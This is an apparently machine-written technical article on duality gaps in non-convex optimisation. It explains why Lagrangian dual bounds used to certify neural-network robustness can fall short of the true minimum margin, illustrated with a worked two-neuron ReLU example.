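# Duality gaps in non-convex optimisation and their effect on neural network robustness certificates

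## Certifying robustness by bounding a minimum

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, alters the class the network assigns to it. One common way to get such a proof is to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer and show that the network's answer is still right. This optimisation problem is non-convex and in general too hard to solve exactly, so certifiers often solve an easier problem, the dual, whose value never exceeds the true minimum. The difference between the two values is the duality gap.

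Researchers became interested in such proofs after discovering that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier misread it. Good accuracy on a test set does not rule this out, because each image has infinitely many others in its neighbourhood and a test set can include only finitely many of them. Robustness can also be stated precisely enough to prove, unlike some other properties we want from a classifier. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is very hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, but that the requirement that small changes not alter the classifier's answer can be written in one line.

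### The margin and its minimum

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function h to every entry of the result:

z = Wx + b, then y = h(z), and y is the input x of the next layer.

The entries of z are the pre-activations. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is flat below zero and has slope one above it. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the hyperbolic tangent are smooth S-shaped alternatives. The last layer usually has no activation. It gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

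The perturbation set contains every input within a distance ε of the original input x₀. It is a box under the l-infinity norm, where each coordinate may change by at most ε, and a ball under the l2 norm, where the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) call a classifier robust at x₀ if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout this set (*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival, so a ten-class problem has nine margins, and the classifier is robust at x₀ if all nine stay positive throughout the set.

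For one rival, certification asks for the sign of

p* = the minimum of the margin, over all x in the perturbation set and all values of the hidden variables that satisfy the layer equations.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, set the problem up this way, with the equations of each layer as constraints. They maximise the violation of the property, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Although the input determines all the other variables, the formulation keeps the hidden variables and their equations because the dual works by loosening those equations.

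The minimum is difficult to compute only because of the activation function h. Without it, the network is linear and its margin has the form w·x + c. The minimum is then w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁ over the l-infinity ball, or w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₂ over the l2 ball.

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y₁ = ReLU(z₁), y₂ = ReLU(z₂).

The correct class has score 2.5 − y₂ and the only other class has score y₁, so the margin is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, and ε = 1 in the l-infinity norm, so both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Checking the four on/off combinations of the two neurons gives the minimum. With both off, the margin is 2.5. With only the first on, it is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, and with only the second on, it is 2.5 − x₁ + x₂. Neither can fall below 0.5. With both on, it is 2.5 − 2x₁, which has a minimum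 of 0.5. Hence p* = 0.5, and the input is robust.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The pairs (z, y) with y = ReLU(z) form a kinked line, which is not convex because (−2, 0) and (2, 2) lie on it but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. The sigmoid's graph is also not convex, because it is curved. In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is a global minimum, but in a problem constrained to these graphs it may not be.

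Going through the on/off patterns, as above, always works for ReLU networks, because once the pattern is fixed every equation is linear and what remains is a linear program when the perturbation set is a box. But k neurons have up to 2ᵏ patterns, and for 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Complexity theory gives little hope of a shortcut that works on every network. A short argument comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Take any graph, give each node i an input xᵢ in [0, 1], and let a network with one hidden layer compute the sum, over all edges, of

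ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If all inputs but one stay fixed, this sum is convex in the remaining one, so moving that input to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger sum, cannot lower the sum. Repeating this for each input shows that the sum reaches its maximum at some point with only zeros and ones. Such a point divides the nodes into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. The maximum of the network is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut. If the margin is a threshold T minus this sum, it stays positive on the whole box exactly when every cut has fewer than T edges. Deciding whether this holds is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

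In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found flaws in the proof. One component, meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1, also allowed other values. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains hard with a single hidden layer and one output. They also traced the hardness to the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes polynomial time when that number is bounded. For sigmoid networks, Dvijotham and colleagues derive NP-hardness from a known result on maximising sums of sigmoids.

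Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bound can stay within a fixed factor of that maximum on every network. The hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights either. Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise to every weight and bias and shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. Both results are worst-case, however, and Soltanalian states that his does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

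What often makes a particular case easier is that many neurons cannot switch within the perturbation set. To find them, a verifier computes pre-activation bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each z. Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. If the layer's inputs lie between the vectors a and c, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of W, then

l = W⁺a + W⁻c + b and u = W⁺c + W⁻a + b.

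Applying the activation to both limits gives the range for the next layer, and the process repeats through the network. A ReLU with l ≥ 0 is the identity on this set, and one with u ≤ 0 is constantly zero. Only the neurons with l < 0 < u are unstable. In the small network, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. Interval bounds tend to loosen as depth grows, because they treat the entries of a layer as if they varied independently.

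### Attacks bound the minimum from above, certificates from below

The margin at any allowed input is at least p*, and an attack searches for an input where the margin is low. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard choice, starts at a point in the perturbation set and repeatedly takes a step to lower the margin, moving back to the nearest allowed point if the step leaves the set. If it reaches a margin of zero or less, the original input is not robust and the point found is a counterexample. Otherwise, the attack establishes only that p* is no higher than the lowest margin found.

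At (0.2, 0.5) in the small network, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The margin there is 1.8 and falls as both inputs grow, so an attack that starts at this point ends at (1, 1) with a margin of 0.5, the true minimum. At (−0.5, 0.2), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there does not move and returns 2.5. That result is 2 above the true minimum, but the error cannot be detected from the second run alone. This is why Dvijotham and colleagues warn that tests against weak attacks can make a fragile network look robust.

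A certifier computes a lower bound on p*, while an attack gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, every margin in the set is positive, so no attack within the set can succeed. Dvijotham and colleagues use both methods to estimate the share of test images that have an adversarial example within a given radius, which would take too much computation to find exactly. Attacks give a lower limit on that share, and dual bounds give an upper limit. On image classifiers with smooth activations, the two limits nearly met for changes of up to two pixel units.

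### Weak duality

The lower bound comes from an idea of Lagrange's. Instead of insisting on an equation, one lets it fail at a price. Write v for all the variables together, V for the simple set in which they range (the perturbation set and the pre-activation bounds), and cᵢ(v) = 0 for the equations to be loosened. The Lagrangian adds each equation to the margin with a multiplier λᵢ, a real number of either sign:

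L(v, λ) = margin(v) + Σ λᵢcᵢ(v).

The dual function g(λ) is the minimum of L(v, λ) over all v in V, including those v that break the equations.

Weak duality states that g(λ) ≤ p* for every λ. At any point v that satisfies the equations, every cᵢ(v) is zero, so L(v, λ) equals the margin for any choice of multipliers. Since g(λ) is the minimum of L(v, λ) over a larger set that includes all these points, it cannot exceed the smallest margin among them, which is p*. This proof does not require convexity. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University stress that the argument covers arbitrary optimisation problems, and notes from Columbia University state the theorem for possibly non-convex ones.

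The best of these bounds is the dual value d*, the maximum of g(λ) over all multipliers. For each fixed v the Lagrangian is linear in λ, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so finding the best multipliers is a concave maximisation problem even when finding the worst perturbation is a non-convex one. A solver can start from any multipliers and stop at any time, since g(λ) is a valid bound at every λ. Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" for this reason. Bad multipliers only weaken the bound, but overestimating the minimum over v could produce a false certificate. For activations whose inner problem has no closed-form solution, the method therefore divides the range of z into pieces and computes a lower bound on each.

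For the small network, attach multipliers to the equations for z₁ and z₂ and leave the ReLUs in the margin:

L = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + λ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + λ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂).

Flipping the sign of x₂ swaps the two neurons. Because of this symmetry, and because g is concave, some best pair has λ₁ = λ₂ = λ. The terms in x then reduce to −2λx₁, with minimum −2|λ|. Each neuron contributes the minimum of λz − ReLU(z) for z between −2 and 2, which lies at one of the two ends and is the smaller of −2λ and 2λ − 2. Adding up:

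- λ = 0 gives 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5
- λ = 1/4 gives 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1
- λ = 1/2 gives 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5
- λ = 3/4 gives 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2

All four numbers are valid lower bounds on p* = 0.5. The best multiplier is 1/2, which gives d* = −0.5, and further computation cannot improve this bound.

The layer equations already imply that z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so dropping the explicit pre-activation bounds would leave p* unchanged, but it would change the dual. The term λz − ReLU(z) is bounded below as z goes to infinity only if λ is at least 1, and as z goes to minus infinity only if λ is at most 0. No λ satisfies both conditions, so without the bounds the dual function would be minus infinity everywhere. Two descriptions of the same network can therefore have very different duals even when their minimum is the same.

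### What the gap decides

The duality gap is p* − d*, and it depends on how the problem is formulated as well as on the network. For the small network, as formulated above, the gap is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. It arises because the dual effectively replaces the kinked ReLU graphs with convex sets that contain them.

For any network and any choice of multipliers, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

computed bound ≤ d* ≤ p* ≤ lowest margin found by an attack.

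A computed lower bound above zero certifies robustness, and an attack value of zero or less gives a counterexample. If the bound is not positive but the attack value is, the result is "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Weak duality makes every dual method sound, at least in exact arithmetic. A verifier is complete if it also certifies every true claim, which a dual method with a positive gap cannot guarantee. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical choice as between complete verifiers, whose search takes exponential time in the worst case, and incomplete verifiers, which solve a relaxation in polynomial time.

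More iterations or a better solver will reduce a shortfall between the computed bound and d*, but the gap between d* and p* remains until someone changes the formulation. A dual bound can certify an input only if d* > 0. Since d* is p* minus the gap, p* must exceed the gap, not merely be positive. The small network is robust, with a minimum margin of 0.5, but its gap is 1, so this dual can never certify it. Raising the constant in the correct class's score from 2.5 to 3.5 increases both p* and d* by 1. The gap is still 1, but p* is now 1.5, and the multiplier 1/2 gives a bound of 0.5, which certifies the input.

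## Why primal and dual values differ in non-convex problems

The small network's true minimum margin is 0.5, but no choice of multipliers raises the dual bound above −0.5. We can see why by considering how low the margin could go if the loosened equations were off by some fixed amount.

### The value function and its convex envelope

Let s be a point of the simple set V, with one value for every variable of the problem, and let c(s) be the vector of amounts by which the loosened equations fail at s. The value function is

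v(u) = the minimum of margin(s) over all s in V with c(s) = u,

and v(u) = +∞ if no point of V fails by exactly u. (The letter v stood for the list of variables until now. From here on it denotes this function.) The original problem allows no failure, so p* = v(0).

The dual function depends on the network only through v. To minimise margin(s) + λ·c(s) over V, one can fix the failure u, find the lowest margin for it, which is v(u), and then choose the best u:

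g(λ) = the minimum over u of v(u) + λ·u.

Hence v(u) ≥ g(λ) − λ·u for every u. With a single equation, the right-hand side is a straight line of slope −λ that touches the graph of v from below and crosses the vertical axis u = 0 at height g(λ). The best multiplier is the one whose line crosses the axis as high as possible. Bertsekas (2008) bases a general account of duality on this picture in *Min Common/Max Crossing Duality*. There, p* is the lowest point that the axis shares with the region above the graph, and d* is the highest point at which a line below that region crosses the axis. With several equations, the line becomes a hyperplane.

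The highest line below a function at a given point reaches exactly as high as the function's closed convex envelope. This gives

d* = v\*\*(0) ≤ v(0) = p\*,

where v\*\* denotes that envelope. The two stars come from the convex conjugate, v\*(y) = the maximum over u of y·u − v(u). Conjugating once gives the dual function, since g(λ) = −v\*(−λ), and conjugating twice gives the closed convex envelope, which is why it also goes by the name of biconjugate. Mishkin, in *Strong Duality via Convex Conjugacy*, derives the same formula for problems with inequality constraints.

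The word "closed" matters only if v jumps at 0. In a convex problem v is convex, so it equals its closed envelope except possibly at such a jump. For example, minimising e⁻ˣ subject to x²/y ≤ 0 and y > 0 is a convex problem. The constraint forces x = 0, so p* = 1. If the limit on x²/y rises from 0 to any u > 0, x can be arbitrarily large, provided y is at least x²/u, and the value drops to 0. The closed envelope at 0 is therefore 0, and the problem has a gap of 1. Slater's condition requires a point where every inequality holds strictly. Mishkin shows that this condition makes the value function of a convex problem continuous near 0, which rules out such gaps. In certification V is closed and bounded and all the functions are continuous, so a gap can occur only if v is not convex.

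Equivalently, the height of v's convex envelope at 0 is the lowest weighted average of v(u) over failures u that average to 0 under the same weights. So d* is the lowest average margin an adversary could reach by mixing several points of V if the equations had to hold only on average over the mixture, not at each point.

A problem with one variable shows all of this. Minimise −z² subject to z = 0, with z in [−1, 1]. Only z = 0 satisfies the equation, so p* = 0. The value function is v(u) = −u² on [−1, 1], an upside-down bowl, and its convex envelope is the flat line at height −1 between the two ends. The dual function is

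g(λ) = the minimum over z of −z² + λz = −1 − |λ|,

because −z² + λz is concave in z and takes its minimum at z = 1 or z = −1. The best multiplier is 0, which gives d* = −1 and a gap of 1. The mixture behind this value has z = 1 half the time and z = −1 the other half. It satisfies z = 0 on average, and its objective is −1.

The same thing happens in the small network. Suppose the equation for z₁ holds and the one for z₂ fails by u₂, so that z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + u₂. If u₂ = 2, the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = z₂ = 2 and a margin of −1.5, the lowest possible in V. If u₂ = −2, z₂ can never be positive, so the second neuron stays off and the margin cannot go below 0.5. The two values of u₂ average to 0, and the two margins average to −0.5, which is the dual bound. A convex value function would therefore be at most −0.5 when both equations hold, but v(0) is 0.5.

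### A redundant constraint can close the gap

Return to minimising −z² subject to z = 0, and add the constraint z² = 0. It removes no solution, because z = 0 already implies it, and p* is still 0. But it brings a second multiplier μ into the Lagrangian:

L = −z² + λz + μz².

With λ = 0 and μ = 1, the Lagrangian is zero for every z, so the dual bound is 0 and the duality gap closes.

The value function now has two arguments, one for each equation. It equals −u₂ on the parabola u₂ = u₁² and is infinite everywhere else. Every point on the parabola except the origin has u₂ > 0, so no average of those points can produce the origin. The envelope therefore equals the function at the origin. The earlier mixture of z = 1 and z = −1 fails the new equation because its average of z² is 1.

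A redundant constraint tightens the dual only if it excludes mixtures that the existing equations allow, as z² = 0 does here. Adding 2z = 0 would change nothing, because its multiplier only adds another multiple of z to a Lagrangian that already contains one. Quadratic constraints on ReLUs tighten the duals of networks in the same way as z² = 0. The gap therefore depends on how much the chosen equations constrain averages.

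### What the dual of a separable problem computes

In many problems the objective is a sum of terms that each have their own variables, and only linear equations connect them:

minimise f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ) subject to A₁x₁ + ... + Aₙxₙ = b, with each xᵢ in its own set Sᵢ.

For such problems, the Lagrangian dual has the same value as the problem obtained by replacing each fᵢ with its convex envelope, so there is no need to compute the convex envelope of v, which would be hard to do directly. Falk proved a version of this in 1969, and Geoffrion proved a counterpart for integer programs in 1974.

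Once the coupling equations have multipliers, minimising the Lagrangian splits into separate problems, each of which minimises fᵢ plus a linear function of xᵢ. Replacing fᵢ with its convex envelope doesn't change the minimum, because a linear function lies below fᵢ exactly when it lies below the envelope. The original problem and the convexified one therefore have the same dual function. The convexified problem has no duality gap, since it is convex and its coupling constraints are linear, so its minimum is d*. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, derive the same result by taking the dual of the dual, which recovers the convexified problem.

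The small network has this form, with two terms −ReLU(z₁) and −ReLU(z₂) and two linear equations that tie them to the inputs. On [−2, 2] the function −ReLU(z) is concave, so its convex envelope is the chord between its ends, −(z + 2)/2. The convexified margin is

2.5 − (z₁ + 2)/2 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁,

and its minimum is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. The search over multipliers arrived at the same value. A certifier that solves this linear program and one that maximises the dual function compute the same bound by different routes, and the equivalence extends to activations in several layers.

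If the constraints are not linear, one has to convexify the objective and the constraints together. Lemaréchal and Renaud (2001), in *A geometric study of duality gaps, with applications*, construct a convex problem with the same dual as a given non-convex one by taking a convex hull in the product of the variable, objective and constraint spaces. The example with z² = 0 shows why the hull must be joint. Replacing −z² by its own envelope, the constant −1, would again give a bound of −1, however one treated the constraint. In the joint hull, the objective is still minus the average of z², so requiring that average to be 0 makes the objective 0 as well.

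### Many terms and few constraints

Convexification also gives a way to bound the gap before solving anything. Udell and Boyd define the non-convexity ρ(f) of a function as the largest vertical distance between the function and its convex envelope. For −z² on [−1, 1], ρ is 1. It is also 1 for −ReLU on [−2, 2], where the distance is largest at z = 0 because the function is 0 and its envelope is −1. A convex function has ρ = 0. In a network with one hidden layer, ρ is therefore 0 for every neuron that enters the margin with a positive sign, since ReLU is convex, and for every neuron that cannot switch within its pre-activation bounds.

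If the sets Sᵢ are convex, a solution of the convexified problem also satisfies the original constraints. Putting it into the original objective raises each term by at most ρ(fᵢ), so the gap is at most the sum of the ρ(fᵢ). When there are many terms and few coupling constraints, a much smaller bound holds.

The improvement rests on the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which came out of work on economies with many consumers. The sum of n sets in m-dimensional space is the set of all points formed by adding one member of each. The lemma states that any point in the convex hull of this sum can be written as a sum of n points, one from the convex hull of each set, with at most m of them outside the original sets. For example, the sum of ten copies of {0, 1} is the set of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and its convex hull is the interval [0, 10]. To reach 6.3, one can add six 1s, three 0s and one 0.3, so only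 one of the ten terms lies outside {0, 1}.

*Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) includes a proof based on counting non-zero weights. It writes the point as a mixture of members of each set, with non-negative weights. The weights must satisfy m equations for the point's coordinates and n more because each set's weights add up to 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, the weights can be chosen so that at most n + m are non-zero. Each of the n sets has at least one non-zero weight, so at most m sets have more than one. Every other set has all its weight on a single member, so it contributes an original point rather than a mixture.

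For a separable problem with m coupling constraints, the pairs (Aᵢxᵢ, fᵢ(xᵢ)) record what each choice of xᵢ contributes to the constraints and the objective. For each i, these pairs form a set in m + 1 dimensions. The convexified optimum lies in the convex hull of the sum of these sets, so at most m + 1 terms need a mixture. Replacing a mixture by its average keeps the constraints satisfied and raises the objective by at most ρ(fᵢ), so the gap is at most the sum of the m + 1 largest non-convexities, however many terms there are. Aubin and Ekeland published a bound of this kind in 1976, which later papers usually quote as min(m + 1, n) times the largest non-convexity. Ekeland had used the same idea in 1974 to explain why Lemaréchal was getting good answers to a large non-convex problem from methods designed for convex ones.

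Udell and Boyd reduce the count by one, to the min(m, n) largest non-convexities. Bi and Tang (2016), in *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation*, attribute this reduction to the optimum lying on the boundary of the hull. No smaller bound holds for every problem. Udell and Boyd give an example with n terms, each of which equals 1 unless its variable reaches 1, when it equals 0, and a single limit B < 1 on the sum of the variables. No variable can reach 1, so p* = n. The envelope of each term is 1 − x, so the convexified minimum is n − B. The gap is therefore B, which can be arbitrarily close to the bound of 1 for any n.

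In other cases the bound is much larger than the actual gap. Udell and Boyd also generated ten random investment problems with 50 projects and 10 limits on exposure to sectors of the economy, where a project fails unless it gets its full funding. The bound on the gap was 10 failed projects, but the true minimum exceeded the convexified one by 0.6 to 2.4.

This argument helps much less for a network, because every neuron adds its own coupling constraint. With one hidden layer of k neurons, there are k possibly non-convex terms and k equations zᵢ = Wᵢx + bᵢ. The min(m, n) largest non-convexities then include all k terms, so the bound is the same sum that was available without the lemma. In the small network, both bounds equal 1 + 1 = 2, while the gap is 1. Eliminating the inputs does not help, because it removes the two equations but turns the limits on x₁ and x₂ into |z₁ + z₂| ≤ 2 and |z₁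 − z₂| ≤ 2, which couple the neurons. Udell and Boyd count the inequalities that can hold with equality at the same time, and two of them do at z = (2, 0), so the count is still two.

Bi and Tang tighten the bound for some problems by measuring how far a function lies above mixtures of only k points. This can be much less than its full non-convexity if the function has many variables. For a function of one variable, however, they show that two points already give the full non-convexity, so the refinement does not tighten the bound for a single neuron. In deeper networks, even the plain sum is useless. The input and output of a hidden neuron must lie on the graph of its activation, which is not a convex set, and the relaxed solution may lie off the graph. The non-convexity is then infinite under Udell and Boyd's definition.

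A tighter bound is available after solving the convexified problem. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) gives a bound that sums the non-convexities of only those terms whose part of the solution is not an extreme point, that is, the terms that use a mixture. In the small network, one solution of the convexified problem has x = (1, 1) and z = (2, 0). The first neuron is at the end of its chord, where the chord meets the function. Only the second is in the middle of its chord, at z₂ = 0, where the chord lies 1 below the function. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the gap.

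### Non-convex problems without a gap

Non-convexity of the objective does not by itself produce a gap, since all that matters is the shape of v. Minimise −z² + z subject to z² ≤ 1, this time giving the constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and letting z range over the whole line. The objective is concave, so its minimum lies at an end of the allowed interval, and p* = −2 at z = −1. If the limit changes from 1 to 1 + u, the minimum becomes

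v(u) = −(1 + u) − √(1 + u),

which is a convex function of u. There is no gap, and the multiplier λ = 3/2 confirms it. The Lagrangian is then z²/2 + z − 3/2, with a minimum of −2.

The primal and dual values are equal for any quadratic objective with one quadratic constraint, in any number of dimensions, provided some point satisfies the constraint strictly. This follows from the S-lemma, associated with Yakubovich. Suppose a quadratic function q₀ is non-negative wherever another quadratic function q₁ is at most zero, and q₁ is negative somewhere. Then some λ ≥ 0 makes q₀ + λq₁ non-negative everywhere. Taking q₀ to be the objective minus the primal optimal value p* gives a multiplier whose dual bound is p*. If the constraint is a Euclidean ball, this is called a trust-region problem, after optimisation methods that rely on a quadratic approximation only within such a ball.

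A box is different, because it takes one quadratic constraint per coordinate. Minimise x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ subject to x₁² ≤ 1, x₂² ≤ 1 and x₃² ≤ 1. The objective is linear in each variable separately, so a minimum lies at a corner. At every corner the objective is 3 or −1, so p* = −1. By symmetry some best multipliers are equal, and the best common value is 1/2, which turns the Lagrangian into

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²/2 − 3/2.

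The maximum-cut problem for a triangle has a duality gap with only three constraints. It can be written as minimising x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ subject to xᵢ² = 1 for each variable, and its minimum is −1. With a multiplier of 1/2 on each constraint, the minimum of the Lagrangian is −1.5, so the gap is 0.5. If all three multipliers are smaller, the Lagrangian has no lower bound, and if all three are larger, its minimum is lower.

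Dvijotham and colleagues approximate a network so that the exact case applies. The network has one hidden layer and an activation with a bounded third derivative, such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, and the perturbation δ lies in an l2 ball of radius ε. They replace each neuron by its second-order Taylor expansion around the original input. The margin then becomes a quadratic function of δ, and optimising it over the ball is a trust-region problem, which semidefinite programming solves to global optimality. The semidefinite program replaces the products δᵢδⱼ with the entries of a matrix Z, and relaxes the exact relation between Z and δ to the condition that a larger matrix built from 1, δ and Z has no negative eigenvalue. Because the ball is the only constraint, the relaxation has the same optimal value as the quadratic problem.

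The only error is then that of the Taylor expansion. For neuron i the neglected part is at most ηᵢ|Wᵢδ|³/6, where ηᵢ bounds the third derivative and Wᵢ is the neuron's row of weights, and |Wᵢδ| is at most ‖Wᵢ‖ε. Adding up over the neurons, with cᵢ for the weight of neuron i in the margin, the trust-region value differs from p* by at most κε³, where

κ = (1/6) Σ ηᵢ|cᵢ|‖Wᵢ‖³.

(Dvijotham and colleagues write cᵢ without the absolute value, but summing the errors requires it.) Subtracting κε³ from the trust-region value gives a valid lower bound on the margin. For 100 sigmoid neurons with |cᵢ| = ‖Wᵢ‖ = 1, where the third derivative is at most 1/8, κ is about 2.1. The error is then at most about 0.002 at ε = 0.1 and at most about 2.1 at ε = 1.

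For still smaller perturbations, they show that a simple iteration finds the exact minimum. Let ν be the length of the margin's gradient at the original input and L a bound on how fast the gradient changes. Each step computes the gradient at the current point, then moves to the point on the ball's surface reached from the centre by going opposite to the gradient. If ε < ν/(2L), these points converge to the global minimum. Both results cover only networks with one hidden layer and l2 perturbations, and they exclude ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero. Dvijotham and colleagues write that the assumptions are strong and do not immediately apply to most practical situations.

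Duality can also be exact because the adversary really is allowed to mix. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi studied an adversary who changes the whole distribution of the data and not one input at a time. The limit is on the Wasserstein distance between the old distribution P₀ and the new one P, which is the least average cost of moving the probability mass of one to the other. If the cost of moving an input from x₀ to x is c(x, x₀) and the allowed distance is r, their duality result, turned from maximising a loss into minimising a margin, is

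min over P of E_P[margin] = max over γ ≥ 0 of E_P₀[min over x of (margin(x) + γc(x, x₀))] − γr.

Here E_P denotes the average over inputs drawn from P. The equality holds under mild continuity conditions, even if the margin is far from convex in x. An average is linear in the distribution, and a mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. The mixtures that cause a gap in the single-input problem are therefore feasible here, so the value function is already convex in r.

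The inner minimisation over x can still be as hard as the original certification problem. Suppose the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and the margin's gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Then any γ > L/2 makes the inner problem strongly convex, because the cost curves upwards more than the margin can curve downwards, and gradient descent finds its minimum. Strong convexity is not guaranteed for a smaller γ, which corresponds to a stronger adversary, and a ReLU network generally has no finite L. If a solver stops at a local minimum, the resulting "bound" may be false even though the duality is exact. The guarantee also concerns only the average margin over a distribution, so attacks may still succeed on some inputs when the average is positive.

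### The duality gap in training

Papers on neural networks also report duality gaps for the training problem, where the data are fixed and the weights are the variables. Pilanci and Ergen showed that training a two-layer ReLU network with a penalty on the squared weights is equivalent to a convex program, with zero duality gap, if the hidden layer is wide enough. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci later proved that deeper linear networks with several outputs do have a gap in their standard form. The gap disappears if one runs several networks in parallel, adds up their outputs and changes the penalty.

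Width helps reduce the duality gap in training for the same reason as in the separable case. The network's outputs on the training examples are a sum of contributions from each neuron or parallel branch, and the coupling constraints require this sum to equal the predictions. The number of constraints depends on the size of the training set, not on the width, so a wide enough network has more terms than constraints. In certification, the weights are fixed and the input varies, and each additional neuron adds an equality constraint. A network that a convex program has trained to the global optimum can therefore still have a large duality gap in certification.

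## What the Lagrangian dual of a network computes

In a network with one hidden layer, attaching multipliers to the layer equations has the same effect as replacing each neuron's contribution to the margin with its convex envelope. In a deeper network, most activations feed another layer and do not enter the margin directly, so their equations need multipliers too. Dvijotham and colleagues attach a multiplier to every equation in the network, and the Lagrangian still splits into small problems that can be solved exactly. The best bound from this dual equals the minimum of a convex problem in which each activation's graph is replaced by its convex hull.

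### Multipliers for every layer

Let the network have n hidden layers. Write y₀ for the perturbed input, zₖ for the pre-activations of hidden layer k and yₖ for its activations, so that

zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ and yₖ = h(zₖ), for k = 1, ..., n.

The margin is c·yₙ + c₀, where c and c₀ are the differences between the output weights and biases of the correct class and those of its rival. The layer equations get multipliers μₖ and the activation equations get multipliers λₖ, with one entry per neuron. (In the examples so far, λ stood for the multipliers on layer equations. From here on those are μ.) The Lagrangian is

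L = c·yₙ + c₀ + Σₖ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖyₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σₖ λₖ·(yₖ − h(zₖ)).

Its variables range over simple sets. The input y₀ lies in the perturbation set, each pre-activation lies between its bounds l and u, and each activation lies between h(l) and h(u). Collecting the terms for each variable gives

- μₖ·zₖ − λₖ·h(zₖ) for the pre-activations of layer k
- (λₖ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁)·yₖ for the activations of every layer except the last
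- (λₙ + c)·yₙ for the activations of the last hidden layer
- −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·y₀ for the input
- c₀ − Σₖ bₖ·μₖ, which is constant.

No term mixes two layers, and within a hidden layer no term mixes two neurons. Each can therefore be minimised on its own.

For fixed μ, the best λ for a neuron below the last hidden layer is w, the neuron's entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. The neuron's two variables, y and z, contribute the minimum of (λ − w)y + μz − λh(z). The choice y = h(z) is always allowed and reduces this expression to μz − wh(z). So for any λ the contribution is at most the minimum of μz − wh(z) over z, and λ = w attains that value. The same argument gives λₙ = −c in the last hidden layer. Dvijotham and colleagues build this in from the start by replacing yₙ with h(zₙ) in the margin.

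With these choices the dual function depends on μ alone:

g(μ) = c₀ − Σₖ bₖ·μₖ + min over y₀ of −(W₁ᵀμ₁)·y₀ + Σ over all neurons of min over z in [l, u] of (μz − λh(z)),

where λₙ = −c and λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ in the earlier layers. Computing λ takes multiplications by transposed weight matrices, the same operation that carries gradients backwards through a network in training. If every μ is zero, g is simply the interval bound, which adds up the lowest contribution each neuron of the last hidden layer could make to the margin.

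The input term is linear in y₀, so its minimum over the l-infinity or l2 ball is its value at x₀ minus ε times a norm of W₁ᵀμ₁, as for the margin of a linear network. Dvijotham and colleagues also allow non-convex sets, such as all images that differ from the original in at most m pixels, by at most ε each. For this set, the sum of the m largest absolute entries of W₁ᵀμ₁ replaces the norm. Because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the bound also covers weighted averages of these images, which can widen the gap.

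### The problem for a single neuron

For an unstable ReLU, μz − λReLU(z) is a straight line of slope μ to the left of zero and another of slope μ − λ to the right. Its minimum must lie at l, at 0 or at u, so the neuron contributes

min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

A stable neuron needs only the two ends of its range, because the function is linear there.

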